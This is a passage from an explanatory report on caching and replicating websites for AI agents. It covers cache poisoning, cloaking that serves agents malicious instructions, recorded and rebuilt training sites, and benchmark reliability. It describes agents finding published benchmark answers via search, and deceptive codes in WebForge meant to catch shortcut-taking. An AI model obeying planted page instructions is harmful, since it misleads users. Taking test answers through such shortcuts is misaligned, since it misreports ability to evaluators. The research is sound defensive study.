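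Site owners can prevent this by ignoring unexpected values or by making the cache treat them as part of the page's identity. If an AI company's fetcher visits while the railway's CDN holds the harmful page, the company may add that page to its own store. The railway can clear its CDN as soon as it notices, but this doesn't remove the AI company's copy.

The AI services match addresses strictly, so an attacker can't easily substitute their own page for the railway's. A cache that matches questions by meaning, like the one in *Asteria*, can't rely on exact addresses in the same way. Its operator would have to guard against passages that attackers write to resemble many common questions, for example by giving more weight to where a passage came from.

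Copies made of many separate files are also vulnerable when some of those files are missing. In *Rewriting History* (2017), Ada Lerner, Tadayoshi Kohno and Franziska Roesner showed that attackers could change how old pages appeared in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public collection of saved websites, without breaking into the archive. If the archive never saved a script that a page depends on, the browser tries to load it from the live web or from a much later capture. Whoever controls that script today can alter what a visitor sees on the old page.

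This matters little for fetchers that read only a page's text, since they don't appear to run scripts. It matters more for a recorded site, which the agent uses in a real browser. Kar and colleagues cut off the network during replay, so their recordings can't load anything from the live web. A missing file may break part of the page, but an outsider can't supply a malicious replacement. A script that was already malicious when the researchers recorded the site would still run.

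### Leaks between users

Sharing stored pages between users could expose private information. Suppose a passenger gives an AI model a link to a booking confirmation that anyone with the link can open. The fetcher downloads and stores the page. If the service later used that copy to answer another customer's question about a different link, that customer could see the passenger's booking.

Chen and colleagues note that shared web caches have leaked private pages this way, by treating two different addresses as the same page. They tested the AI services for this problem with personalised links and found no leak. Because the services treat different addresses as different pages, another customer would normally need the passenger's exact link, which would open the live page anyway. The stored copy therefore adds risk mainly after the railway has deleted the page or disabled the link, when the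 copy may remain readable for a while.

Anthropic's fetcher reuses even pages that a site marks "private". On public websites, 81% of its answers about such pages came from an old copy, which another customer's question could have put in the store. A fetcher that isn't logged in sees only what any visitor with the address would see, so most of these copies probably contain nothing secret. The risk would be much greater for an agent that browses with the user's login, so its store should keep each user's pages separate.

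The retrieval time that Anthropic's API reports might also reveal other users' activity. If an obscure page was last retrieved two hours ago, somebody probably asked about it then. This doesn't identify the person, but it could matter for an unpublished document whose address only a few people know. A store could avoid the problem by reporting only a rough age, but users would then find it harder to judge whether an answer is out of date.

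### Pages that only agents see

A website can send agents a different page from the one it shows people, which is called cloaking. In *A Whole New World* (2025), Shaked Zychlinski described how a site could recognise an AI agent by technical traces of its browser and send it a page with malicious instructions, while people visiting the same address saw nothing unusual. Fetchers that include their names in every request, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's do, are even easier to identify.

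In the experiment by Seiden and colleagues, most chatbots repeated facts that the test websites had shown only to particular crawlers. A dishonest shop could use the same technique to show agents better reviews than it shows customers.

Storing pages makes cloaking more effective because the site has to serve the false version only to the program that downloads the page. Every answer drawn from that copy is then based on the false version. If a user doubts the answer and clicks on the source, the browser shows the accurate version, and the user may conclude that the AI model made a mistake.

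An AI company could look for cloaking by downloading some pages a second time with an ordinary browser's name and comparing the two versions. But this would add to the load on websites and require the company to disguise its fetcher from sites that have good reasons to identify it. It would also raise many false alarms. Chen and colleagues note that a fetcher may receive a different version of a page than another visitor because of its location, its language or the site's rules for bots. Prices and news headlines can also change between the two downloads.

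Some sites deliberately show bots irrelevant pages. In March 2025, Cloudflare introduced AI Labyrinth, which uses links hidden from people to lead misbehaving crawlers into a maze of AI-generated pages. This is meant to waste the crawlers' time and identify them. Cloudflare said the pages contained real scientific facts, to avoid spreading misinformation, but the pages are unrelated to the website that appears to publish them. If a crawler adds such a page to a search index, an agent could later find a text about biology under a railway's address and treat it as the railway's own.

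Separate editions for agents, such as the Markdown pages that Cloudflare offers, make deception harder to spot because the agent and human versions are supposed to differ. A digital signature could prove that a railway published both editions, but not that both give the same luggage rules. Checking that requires comparing their meaning, and a model that did so would itself have to read the untrusted text.

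## How is a website that an agent can click through reproduced?

A stored page is enough for an agent that only reads, but an agent that is learning to buy tickets needs a site that responds to its clicks. Researchers first built such replicas in two ways. In 2017, Tianlin Shi, Andrej Karpathy and colleagues presented World of Bits, which replayed saved web traffic so that agents could use approximate copies of websites offline. According to Kar and colleagues, World of Bits was limited to simple, small tasks. In 2023, Shuyan Zhou, Frank Xu and colleagues instead hosted working websites themselves for WebArena, including a shop, a forum and a code-hosting service. WebArena has 812 tasks but only five sites, which people assembled by hand. Newer projects automate both methods, and a third method uses a language model to generate the pages without an underlying website.

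### Recording a site and playing it back

WEBLICA, the system that Kar and colleagues published in May 2026, makes a recorded site in five steps:

1. An agent tries a task on the live site while software saves every request and response.
2. The software replays the session and notes each request that no longer matches a saved one.
3. It compares these requests with similar saved ones to find the parts that changed between visits.
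4. It writes rules for that site that ignore those parts. It also makes up replies to requests that the task doesn't need, such as those for visitor statistics.
5. It replays the session with the network cut off, and the researchers keep the task only if the agent can still complete it.

To see why the rules are necessary, suppose the agent searches for a train on an invented railway site, and the browser sends this request:

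`/trains?from=Moscow&to=StPetersburg&date=2026-10-04&t=1789905600&sid=k7f2`

The value *t* is a timestamp, in seconds since the start of 1970, and *sid* is a code for this visit. When the software replays the session a day later, the browser sends almost the same request:

`/trains?from=Moscow&to=StPetersburg&date=2026-10-04&t=1789992113&sid=p3x9`

An exact comparison finds no match, so the agent would get an error instead of a list of trains. But the two requests differ only in *t* and *sid*. With a rule that ignores both, each request shortens to the same text, and the software returns the saved list:

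`/trains?from=Moscow&to=StPetersburg&date=2026-10-04`

A rule can also ignore too much. If it also ignored the date, an agent that searched for 5 October would get the trains for 4 October and might learn that the date field doesn't matter. The test in step 5 should catch a rule that ignores too little, because pages then fail to load. It is less likely to catch one that ignores too much, because an agent repeating the original search still gets the right page.

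Kar and colleagues took their tasks from a collection that covers 146,000 websites and recorded 15,600 environments and tasks. The selection favours sites that replay reliably and tasks that the recording agent could already do. Difficult tasks on complicated sites are more likely to be left out, even though they might be more useful to practise.

### Why a recording can't answer a new action

A recording of a search for trains on 4 October can't supply the results for 5 October, because it contains what the server sent but not the program that generated it. The scripts in the recorded pages still run, so the agent can open a menu or choose another day in the calendar, but only the railway's server could produce the list of trains for that day.

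More recording helps only up to a point. If every page offered 20 possible actions, a five-step task would have 20⁵, or 3.2 million, routes. Many of them lead to the same pages, so one recording covers more than one route, but no number of recordings can include everything an agent might type into a search box. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) describes the same gap in datasets of browsing sessions, which contain only the action taken at each step and not the results of the alternatives.

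Lasting changes are a separate problem. Suppose the agent opens its cart, finds it empty, adds a ticket and opens the cart again. The browser may send the same request both times, but the correct responses differ. Software that matches requests only by their content can't determine which cart to show. It could return the responses in the order they were recorded, but this works only while the agent follows that order. Kar and colleagues acknowledge that such tasks are difficult to capture in recordings.

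During training, gaps in the recording could count against an agent that did nothing wrong. A language model judges each attempt from the screenshots and can label it a "website failure" if a blank page or dead button stopped an agent that was making reasonable progress. The researchers discard those attempts, which is fair to the agent but also loses attempts in which it tried something new. The judge can also be wrong, as its verdicts agreed with people's only 88% of the time.

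### Rebuilding a site with a coding agent

A rebuilt site can answer a search for 5 October because it has a working search program and its own data. Kar and colleagues had the coding agent Claude Code write 2,810 small sites to complement their recordings. Each combines a skill to practise, such as picking a date, with a random type of website and visual style, because the sites came out too much alike without the random choices. These sites have no server program or database, so the browser keeps track of things like the contents of a cart.

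Four other projects from 2026 use databases. In March, *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* introduced VeriEnv, which copies real websites. In June, *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) described FaraEnvs, six sites that cover email, calendars, media streaming, machine-learning experiments, marketplaces and scheduling. In August, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated 500 invented sites for *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*. In November, *WebHarbor* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presented copies of 153 websites, including Airbnb and YouTube, with 3,518 tasks.

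The coding agents in these projects start from different material. VeriEnv's coding agent gets screenshots, which show what a site looks like but not what its buttons do. Awadallah and colleagues recorded people using the original services, so their coding agent could also see what happened after each click. WebHarbor's coding agents explore the live site in a browser and can download its images, although the team acknowledges that others may hold rights to the images. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues start with only a description of the kind of site they want.

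No one can copy Amazon's whole catalogue, so WebHarbor uses tasks to decide how much of a site to build. A coding agent works through each task on the unfinished copy until it reaches something the copy can't do. The agent then adds the missing page, form or data, resets the site and starts the task again. It repeats this until it can complete every task from start to finish.

A site can support a task and still make it too easy. If a search for a morning train under a certain price returned only one train, the agent could choose correctly without reading the price. WebHarbor's instructions therefore require at least six results for a natural search, and at least five alternatives that each fail exactly one condition. In the train search, one alternative might be slightly too expensive and another might leave in the afternoon. The coding agents must also check that search results don't reveal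 an answer that the agent is meant to find on another page.

Realistic data also has to be consistent. The FaraEnvs email site contains the inbox of an employee at a small IT company, with recurring colleagues and calendar invitations that match the projects in the messages. This lets an agent practise tasks that require several related messages, which would be impossible with an inbox of random text.

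### Starting again from the same point

Agents repeat a task many times during training, so the site has to be reset after each attempt. WebHarbor and FaraEnvs use SQLite, a kind of database that keeps all its data in one file, so software can reset a site by replacing that file with a saved original. A reset in WebHarbor took a median of 6 seconds, including the time to transfer data.

WebHarbor requires the restored file to match the original byte for byte. A program can change the file when it starts, even without changing any of the data, so the instructions tell the coding agent to make the program check whether the data already exists before it writes anything.

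Some of VeriEnv's reset scripts were less careful and filled the database with new random data, which changed the correct answers to tasks. When four graduate students examined samples from VeriEnv, they found that 90% of the tasks were possible but only 76% of the automatic checks judged them correctly. These resets were the most common cause of errors. VeriEnv says that running the checking programs again can detect and fix such errors.

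### One task and its check

One VeriEnv task takes place on a copy of apartments.com. The agent has to sort the apartments in Columbus, Ohio, by price and give the name and minimum monthly price of the first one.

When VeriEnv creates the task, a short program searches the site's data for Columbus and picks the cheapest result. VeriEnv then turns that result into a fixed rule that the agent's answer must include "The Charles at Bexley" and "2938". This rule gives the same answer the same verdict every time and doesn't require a language model.

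But elsewhere the paper gives "Reed-Hill Apartments" as the required name for the same task. It doesn't explain the difference, but a reset that filled the database with new data could have caused it. An agent that sorted the new listings correctly would then fail a check written for the old ones.

A task that changes something needs a different kind of check. On *WebHarbor*'s copy of the website of Compass, an estate agency, one task is to submit exactly one inquiry about selling a home while leaving the user's profile unchanged. The software saves copies of the database from before and after the attempt where the agent can't access them. For such tasks, *WebHarbor* requires every requested change to be present and nothing unrelated to have changed. An agent that submitted the inquiry twice should therefore fail, even if the last page displayed a normal confirmation.

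Awadallah and colleagues also compare the database before and after, but use a language model to check whether the differences match the task. This helps when a task has too many correct results for a script to list, such as emailing a colleague that the user will be late. But the model may also accept a wrong message, whereas WebHarbor's scripts can reject a valid solution that their writers didn't think of.

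### How many rebuilt sites work properly?

Coding agents can produce convincing pages with broken processes behind them. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues found an average of 12.4 defects in each of their 500 sites before repairs, and only 48.6% of the tasks were possible. They distinguish four main types of defect, which on a railway site might look like this:

| Type of defect | Example on a railway site |
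|---|---|
| Structural | The link to the checkout leads nowhere |
| Content | A train departs at 27:00 |
| Consistency | The fare in the list differs from the fare on the train's own page |
| Feasibility | The order form has no field for the passenger's name, so nobody can submit it |

Content and structural defects were the most common. Feasibility defects were rarer but the most likely to make a task impossible, so an agent trained on such a site would get no reward for many tasks, whatever it did.

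The researchers therefore have automated checkers look for defects, and a repair program fixes them one at a time. It prioritizes defects that are severe, affect many pages and tasks, or cause other defects, and gives lower priority to those that are complicated to fix. It stops when no critical defects remain and each task has at least one sequence of actions that completes it. This raised the share of tasks that could be completed to 94.8%.

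These sites also limit what each button can change. Scrolling and opening pages follow fixed rules. When the agent presses a button such as "buy", the software proposes a change to the database, but another part of the software has to approve it. If *U*(*s*, *a*) is the set of changes allowed when the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, the site applies a proposed change *δ* only if

*δ* ∈ *U*(*s*, *a*).

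On a railway site, pressing "buy" could add an order and mark one seat as sold, but it couldn't change the price of another train. If the software proposed a price change anyway, the site would reject it.

The four students rated the appearance of VeriEnv's sites 4.7 out of 5. On the sites where they could test each feature, sign-up worked on 94%, login on 95%, search on 81%, filters on 88%, and navigation and forms on all of them. If these faults occurred independently and every site had all six features, about 36% of the sites would have at least one broken feature, even though each feature works on most sites.

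In a pilot study of 26 sites, the WebHarbor team found broken or shallow interactions on 14 and visual defects on 13. Coding agents often overlooked these problems, but people noticed them easily. The team therefore had reviewers compare each copy with the original and try every task, usually in two or three rounds of one to two hours each. For 153 sites, that is roughly 300 to 900 hours of work, all by volunteers. VeriEnv needs no reviewers. It takes an average of 83.5 minutes and costs an average of $3.60 per site, so 153 sites would cost about $550.

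Despite that average, some VeriEnv sites never worked. The paper reports a total of 149 sites with 7,400 tasks, but its analysis of failures starts with 136 sites, of which 39 failed. The researchers trained their agents on the remaining 97. The most common problems were missing start-up scripts and failures to generate tasks.

### Pages that a language model makes up

In a model-generated site, a language model reads the current page and an action, such as clicking "Search", and writes the next page. The site has no program or database that could fail to start. The model is often called a world model because it predicts how the agent's surroundings will change. It usually reads and writes each page as an accessibility tree, a text outline of the page's headings, links, buttons and fields. Browsers also provide these outlines to screen readers.

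*WebWorld* (Alibaba's Qwen team and Zhejiang University, February 2026) trained such models on 1.06 million browsing sessions and related examples. In 293,000 sessions, a program clicked and typed at random on websites for 3 to 10 steps. In another 94,000, agents completed set tasks, and in 38,000, agents explored websites for up to 30 steps with goals of their own. The researchers converted many sessions into other formats, such as HTML, so the models could also predict pages in those formats.

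The training rewards the model for giving a high probability to the page that really came next. For a session of *T* steps, it minimises

−Σ log *P*(*s*ₜ₊₁ | *I*, *h*ₜ), summed over *t* = 0, …, *T* − 1,

where *I* is the instruction, *h*ₜ the history of pages and actions so far, and *s*ₜ₊₁ the next page. The model can apply what it has learned from thousands of booking forms to one it has never encountered, which a recording can't do.

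The choice of training data can also make the model's predictions less realistic. WebWorld removed steps in which an action had no visible effect, because the cause was often a slow connection or a page that failed to load. But clicking a greyed-out button on a real website also does nothing. A model trained on few such cases may learn that every click changes something, and an agent that practises on its pages could learn the same.

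Most of a page usually stays the same after a click, so a model that rewrites the whole page has many chances to change something by accident. *DynaWeb* reduces this problem by having the model describe only the change. It trains the model only to write this description, which the model then applies to the old page without further training.

### How errors build up

The formula above also shows why long sessions are difficult. During training, the history *h*ₜ contains real pages. When an agent uses the finished model, the history is mostly pages the model wrote. If the model leaves the return ticket out of the cart on page four, it writes page five from a history with the wrong cart.

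Suppose each new page has a 98% chance of containing no serious error, regardless of the pages before it. The chance that *n* pages contain no serious error is then 0.98ⁿ, which is about 90% for 5 pages and 55% for 30. Real errors aren't independent, because a mistake on one page often causes another on the next. Many errors also won't affect the agent's task.

For practice, pages that contradict each other are worse than pages that consistently differ from the real railway's. If the model invents a 9:40 train and includes it in every later list, the agent can still practise choosing and booking it. But if the train disappears at the checkout, the agent may be penalised for a correct choice.

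A model can avoid some contradictions by reading more of the session's history. Several earlier web world models used only the most recent page, so a seat the agent had chosen two pages earlier could disappear. WebWorld can use up to 30 turns of history. WebWorld reports consistently good results, including in long sessions, but a language model judged whether each page correctly showed the effect of the action and whether the page was distinguishable from a real one. Its scores are weaker evidence than a database check, because a page with an invented fare can look real.

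### Search results without a search engine

A language model can also stand in for a search engine. In *ZeroSearch*, Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) wanted to train models to search without paying for the hundreds of thousands of real searches that training can require. They first had a model use a real search engine, and collected its searches along with the documents it received. A language model then labelled each document as useful if it contained enough information to answer the search, and as noisy if it didn't. The researchers then trained another model to write both kinds of document.

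When the agent searches, this model receives the search terms, the original question and the correct answer, then writes five documents of about 30 words each. One word in its instructions determines whether the documents are useful or noisy. For a question about which city hosted an event, a useful document might name the city, while a noisy one might only describe the event.

The researchers make the searches harder as training goes on. At step *i* of *m*, the probability of noisy documents is

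*p*ᵢ = *p*ₛ + (*b*^(*i*/*m*) − 1) / (*b* − 1) × (*p*ₑ − *p*ₛ),

where *p*ₛ is the probability at the start, *p*ₑ the probability at the end, and *b* is normally 4. If the probability rises from 0 to 50%, it is still only about 17% halfway through and 30% after three quarters. The agent thus has time to learn how to search before it has to deal with many bad results. No real search engine offers this kind of control.

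Errors have less chance to build up here because the model writes each set of results from the question and its answer, not from the previous results. But these instructions don't ensure that the sets agree, so two of them might give different founding dates for the same company.

The method works only for training, where the researchers already know the answers. If a user asked such a system whether tomorrow's train was running, nobody could give the model the correct answer, and it would make one up. Sun and colleagues paid no search fees, but they used four graphics processors to run the imitation search engine and another four to train the agent.

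### Comparing the three methods

| | Recorded site | Rebuilt site | Model-generated site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Real pages, but only the recorded ones | Good where the makers built and tested it | Plausible pages for any action, with invented content |
| Lasting changes | Only as recorded | Yes, usually in a database | Only if the model stays consistent |
| Logins | Only as recorded | Yes, with test accounts | The model can only imitate one |
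| Cost | A session on the live site and rules for each site | From $3.60 a site, plus any human review | A large training set, then computing for every page |
| Speed | No internet delay | 50 to 150 milliseconds per action on WEBLICA's sites | The model has to write each page |
| When the real site changes | Record it again | Change the code, data and checks | Train the model again or give it current pages |

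Rebuilt sites handle logins in different ways. WebArena normally starts each task with the agent already logged in, while nearly a third of WebHarbor's tasks require the agent to log in with a test account's email address and password. A recorded login is less useful because the software can only replay its outcome. The recording may also contain a real person's password or session code, so researchers should record only accounts made for the purpose.

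The drop in time per action from about 1.5 seconds to between 50 and 150 milliseconds applies to the sites that Kar and colleagues had Claude Code write, though their recorded sites also run without internet delays. Actions became roughly ten times faster or more, but training as a whole became only 30–40% faster. Much of the remaining time probably goes to the agent's model, which must read a screenshot and choose what to do before each action.

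How quickly a model-generated site loads depends mostly on the length of the page. If a page outline has 2,000 tokens and the model writes 100 tokens a second, the agent waits 20 seconds, far longer than on most live sites. More hardware can generate many pages at once, so training may still progress quickly, but each attempt remains slow.

Websites change often enough that upkeep takes substantial work. WebVoyager is a 2024 set of 643 tasks on 15 live websites. When the WebHarbor team tried its tasks, 22% were out of date because the websites had changed. A replica keeps its tasks valid, but it does so by preserving an old version of the site.

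A new recording captures the current pages, but if the railway has renamed the parameters in its requests, the old rules may no longer work. VeriEnv could rebuild a site from new screenshots for a few dollars, though a coding agent that starts over may change parts that haven't changed on the real site. Editing the existing copy avoids this, but somebody has to notice what changed on the real site.

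A world model's knowledge also becomes outdated. *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (2026) describes an earlier system that looks up outside information while it predicts pages, to reduce outdated and invented content. For example, if the railway adds a required passport field to its order form, such a system could find the new rule and include the field without being retrained.

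## Does what an agent does on a replica predict what it does on the live site?

Practice on replicas makes agents better at using live websites, at least for the fairly small models that researchers have tested. But an agent's score on a replica is a poor predictor of its score on the live site. Replica scores can help to rank agents when the tasks are similar, but the percentages rarely match those on live sites.

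Both findings can be true. Suppose practice on an imitation of a railway's site raises an agent's success rate there to 90%, and its success rate on the real site from 25% to 40%. The practice helped on the real site, but 90% was a poor estimate of the agent's success there.

### Practice on invented sites

*An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduced Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 popular live websites. Many later projects use this set to measure progress. Kar and colleagues tested Weblica-8B, the largest model they trained on their replicas, on Online-Mind2Web and two other sets of live-site tasks: DeepShop, which covers shopping, and WebTailBench, which covers less common tasks. On each set, another language model judged whether the agent had succeeded. The table compares Weblica-8B with Qwen3-VL-8B, the model that Kar and colleagues started from.

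| Test | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web (live) | 28.6% | 39.2% | 10.6 |
| DeepShop (live) | 24.1% | 34.2% | 10.1 |
| WebTailBench (live) | 21.8% | 33.5% | 11.7 |
| New invented sites | 56.9% | 70.6% | 13.7 |

The average gain on live sites was 10.8 points, about four fifths of the gain on invented sites, so most of the improvement carried over. But even after training, the agent succeeded about twice as often on invented sites as on live ones.

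Some of the gain came from demonstrations. Before the reinforcement learning, the model learned to imitate 51,700 successful sessions by a larger model. These sessions seem to come from live websites, since Kar and colleagues mention timeouts and changed sites among the reasons other sessions failed. They report that reinforcement learning added more than imitation did, so imitation would account for less than half of the 10.6-point gain on Online-Mind2Web. The smaller models depended more on imitation.

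### Recorded or invented sites?

Kar and colleagues also trained one version of the model only on recorded sites and another only on invented ones. The version trained on recorded sites scored 35.3% on Online-Mind2Web, 35.8% on DeepShop and 30.2% on WebTailBench. The version trained on invented sites scored 39.2%, 34.2% and 33.5%. Both clearly beat the original model, and the difference between them on DeepShop is no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

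Invented sites may have done better because they let an agent practise tasks that make lasting changes, such as filling a cart, which are hard to record. But they also had an advantage on Online-Mind2Web, because the researchers chose which skills the sites should teach by having a model attempt the test's tasks and listing the skills involved. Agents trained on the sites therefore practised the skills that the test measures, though not its actual tasks. OSU NLP, the Ohio State University group that maintains the test, asks developers not to train on it. Using a list of skills reveals much less than using the answers would, but it still makes the test less independent.

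It is also unclear whether training on both recordings and invented sites works better than training on invented sites alone. Kar and colleagues describe training on 10,000 tasks of each kind, yet their main model's three scores on live sites are identical to those of the version trained only on invented sites. They also write that their first attempts at mixing the two brought no further improvement.

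### Copies of the sites in the test

Awadallah and colleagues tested more directly whether a copy of a website prepares an agent for the original. They built replicas of Allrecipes, Apple, Hugging Face and GitHub, and had an agent based on GPT-5.4 complete tasks on them. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model on these sessions, then tested it on the four live sites. For comparison, they trained the same model on a small amount of data from unrelated sites.

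With the replica sessions added to its training data, the model's success rate on the live sites rose from 73.4% to 83.4%, as scored by the judge from WebVoyager, the set of tasks on 15 live websites. The rate rose on all four sites, by 5 to 13.5 points. The model learned something useful from the replicas even though their layout, adverts and loading times differed from those of the live sites. But adding the replica sessions also gave it more training data in total. A comparison with an equal amount of extra data from unrelated sites would show how much of the gain came from copying these four.

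The VeriEnv paper, *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, tested a harder kind of transfer by excluding the test's websites from training. On 220 Online-Mind2Web tasks, the success rate rose from 13.2% to 20.5% for Qwen3-4B and from 11.4% to 24.6% for Llama-3.2-3B. The judge was WebJudge-7B, a small model that Xue and colleagues trained to help assess screenshots.

Llama did almost as well when it was trained on ADP, a collection of existing agent data, instead of on replicas. It reached 24.1%, one task fewer out of 220. The researchers attribute this to overlap between ADP and the test. ADP lowered Qwen's score, so the better argument for VeriEnv is that it helped both models.

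The VeriEnv paper also claims that the gap between imitation and reality is much smaller for websites than for robots. Its experiment on mastering a single site can't support this claim, because the researchers cloned WebArena sites, which are themselves replicas. Zhang and colleagues likewise report that training on their repaired sites transfers to WebArena, WebShop and MiniWoB++, none of which is live.

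### Is the live web a better place to practise?

*WebHarbor* compares training agents on replicas with training them on live websites. Two agents with 4 billion parameters each started from the same model and were trained with the same reinforcement learning method. OpenWebRL-4B trained on 2,102 tasks across 704 live websites, and WebHarbor-4B trained on 2,288 tasks across 123 replicas.

| Agent | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web |
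|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 60.2% | 47.0% |
| After practice on live sites | 74.1% | 67.0% |
| After practice on replicas | 81.2% | 70.4% |

An agent that practised on replicas did better on live sites than one that had practised on the live sites themselves. One plausible reason is that replicas don't block agents or time out, so fewer attempts are wasted. Replicas also let the agent practise logging in and changing saved data, which developers avoid having agents do on live sites.

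However, the WebHarbor team took the other two agents' scores from the OpenWebRL paper, so the agents probably visited the live sites at different times. All the scores leave out invalid attempts, such as those a CAPTCHA stopped. The Online-Mind2Web judge was a version of AgentTrek, a method that Xue and colleagues found to agree poorly with people. The results are good evidence that replicas can match live sites for training, but weaker evidence that replicas are better.

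The WebVoyager result is easier to interpret, because the team kept its replicas of those 15 websites out of training. For Online-Mind2Web, the agent had trained on copies of many of the test's websites, though with different tasks.

These live tests also provide little evidence about the tasks for which replicas are most useful. Of the 139 Online-Mind2Web tasks with valid attempts from all three agents, 128 involved only finding information. On WebArena, WebHarbor-4B beat OpenWebRL-4B by 21.4 points on transactions. On WebHarbor's own test, its largest advantages were in logging in (13.3 points), working across several pages (12.6) and changing saved data (10.8). But both tests use replicas, so these results don't establish that an agent that has learned to buy tickets on a replica is better at buying real ones, though it may well be.

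### Do replicas rank agents correctly?

A company can use a replica to choose between two agents if the better agent there is also better on live sites, even if the replica doesn't predict their exact scores. WebHarbor tested whether rankings carry over by running four agents on WebVoyager's live sites and on its own copies of those sites.

| Agent | Live sites | Replicas |
|---|---|---|
| Orchard-4B | 74.1% | 78.5% |
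| Qwen3-VL-235B | 66.4% | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 55.9% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 52.6% | 62.8% |

The four agents rank in the same order in both columns, which would happen by chance one time in 24. But the gaps between their scores are very different. GPT-5.1 was 10.5 points behind Qwen3-VL-235B on the live sites but only 1.7 points behind on the replicas, so someone who saw only the replica scores might consider the two equal.

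A replica can also rank two agents in the opposite order from the live site if its tasks are unlike the work the agents will do. Practice on live sites raised OpenWebRL-4B's scores on live tests by 14 to 20 points but lowered its scores on replicas. On WebHarbor's own test of 306 tasks, graded by scripted checks, it scored 19.7% with the practice and 29.1% without it. On WebArena, it scored 20.4% with the practice and 26.1% without it. The likely reason is that the live tests mostly involve finding information, while many tasks on the replicas require a login or change saved data.

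Kar and colleagues report more encouraging results. They tested three sizes of their model, each before and after training, and compared the resulting six models in all 15 possible pairs. In 14 pairs, the model that did better on the invented sites also did better on all three live sets. The remaining two models were nearly tied everywhere. But all six models belong to one family, in which the larger ones usually do better, so they are easy to rank.

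Replicas are not always easier than live sites, either. Fara-7B, an earlier model by Awadallah and colleagues trained only on the open web, completed 73.5% of tasks in WebVoyager, which uses live sites, but only 18.8% of tasks on their six replicas of services such as email and calendars.

The software that connects a model to the browser can matter more than whether the site is real. On WebHarbor's test, GPT-5.5 completed 26.9% of tasks with a basic program for controlling the browser and 79.7% with OpenCode, a coding agent equipped with browser tools. Comparing replica and live scores is informative only if the software, the kind of task and the judge stay the same.

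### Why early live scores were too high

By early 2025, several developers had reported success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager. Xue and colleagues then tested six agents on Online-Mind2Web and had people judge every attempt. Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, succeeded on 61% of the tasks. Of the newer agents, only Operator and Claude Computer Use 3.7 beat SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024.

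WebVoyager also uses live websites, so this is not a gap between replicas and the live web. WebVoyager's tasks were too easy, and its automatic judge often disagreed with people. A program that only searched Google and opened a result solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks, compared with 22% on Online-Mind2Web. In its rules, OSU NLP now tells developers to start each task on the named website, because an agent that starts from Google may choose an easier site.

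*Emergence WebVoyager* also found a lower score with stricter rules for wording tasks, handling failures and judging results. Operator succeeded on 68.6% of the tasks in this version. Awadallah and colleagues list 87.0% for Operator on the original set, a figure taken from OpenAI's release or a leaderboard. Both tests used live sites, yet the scores differ by about 18 points, which is more than most of the training gains in this field.

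Scores on Online-Mind2Web have risen since then. SeeAct with GPT-5 had the best result, 42.3%, in independent runs for the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025). In 2026, Awadallah and colleagues reported 72.3% for a model with 27 billion parameters and 83.4% for their agent based on GPT-5.4. Agents have almost certainly improved, but the teams used different software and procedures, so the difference in scores overstates or understates the progress by an unknown amount. The Princeton leaderboard can't resolve this for newer models because the team has paused adding them, according to its *Online Mind2Web* page.

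Replica tests are also starting to become too easy for the strongest models. GPT-6 Astra completed 86.7% of WebHarbor's test according to scripted checks and 95.4% according to a more lenient judge. The test can still distinguish between small models, but the strongest have little room left to improve on it.

### What a live test can't hold still

Live tests lose tasks as websites change. Xue and colleagues examined 650 tasks from the original Mind2Web, a 2023 dataset of saved pages, and found that 47% had become impossible or had an outdated recorded solution. Even when a task still works, its correct answer can change, as with finding the cheapest train next Friday. *TimeWarp* (2026) adds that major redesigns happen over long periods, so measuring how well an agent copes with them on the live web means repeating the test for years.

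Websites also treat visitors differently. The WebHarbor team mentions regional restrictions and found that bot detection blocked about 38% of Online-Mind2Web tasks. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) points out that failures on live sites can reflect the site's restrictions as well as the agent's limitations.

Researchers handle blocked tasks in different ways. VeriEnv removed 80 of the 300 tasks. Awadallah and colleagues used a hosted browser service that sites block less often, then retried the blocked tasks without it. They also updated expired dates and averaged three runs.

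Leaving out blocked tasks is reasonable when measuring the agent's skill, but for a user, a blocked agent has failed. If bot detection blocks 38% of tasks and the agent completes 70.4% of the rest, it completes about 44% of all the user's tasks. The agent's score on a replica without bot checks predicts the 70.4% at best.

### Fixed collections for research agents

Agents that search the web to answer difficult questions have similar problems. The search engine's index changes, pages disappear, and one developer may use a better search engine than another. If an agent fails, it may have searched badly, or the search engine may have missed the right page.

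OpenAI's BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) takes 830 of these questions and replaces live search with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. The collection includes supporting documents for each answer, which people verified, and misleading documents that look relevant. Because every agent searches the same collection, researchers can compare search methods using the same model. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly with keyword search and 70.1% with search by meaning.

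That difference would be hard to measure on the live web, where both the pages and the search engine can change between runs. But the collection is also easier than the web, because its builders made sure it contains the evidence for each question. A real user may ask about something that no page covers, or that only a page behind a login covers. The score is best for comparing models and search methods, and it doesn't predict how often an agent will answer real users correctly.

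### Finding the answers instead of working them out

An agent with live search can also find the test itself. Researchers publish their questions and answers so that others can check the results, and people copy them into papers, blogs and datasets. An agent that searches for the exact wording of a question may find the answer next to it.

In *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), Ziwen Han and colleagues at Scale AI found that for about 3% of test questions, search agents reached a copy of the question and its answer on the dataset site Hugging Face. When the researchers blocked the site, accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%, so the effect on a whole test was small. It can grow as more people discuss the test online.

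Blocking one website doesn't remove copies of a benchmark's answers from other sites. OpenAI encrypts BrowseComp's published questions and answers so that ordinary searches won't find them, but this fails once somebody posts them in plain text. A fixed collection of documents is a much better defence, because its builders can check it for leaked answers once and nobody can add new ones. But it doesn't help if the model saw the answers during training. An agent could then answer correctly without any documents, so researchers should also test it that way.

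Rebuilt sites can leak answers too, for example in code that the browser downloads. *WebForge* (2026) describes generated websites that encrypt their stored data and include deceptive codes to catch agents that take shortcuts.

### What replicas leave out

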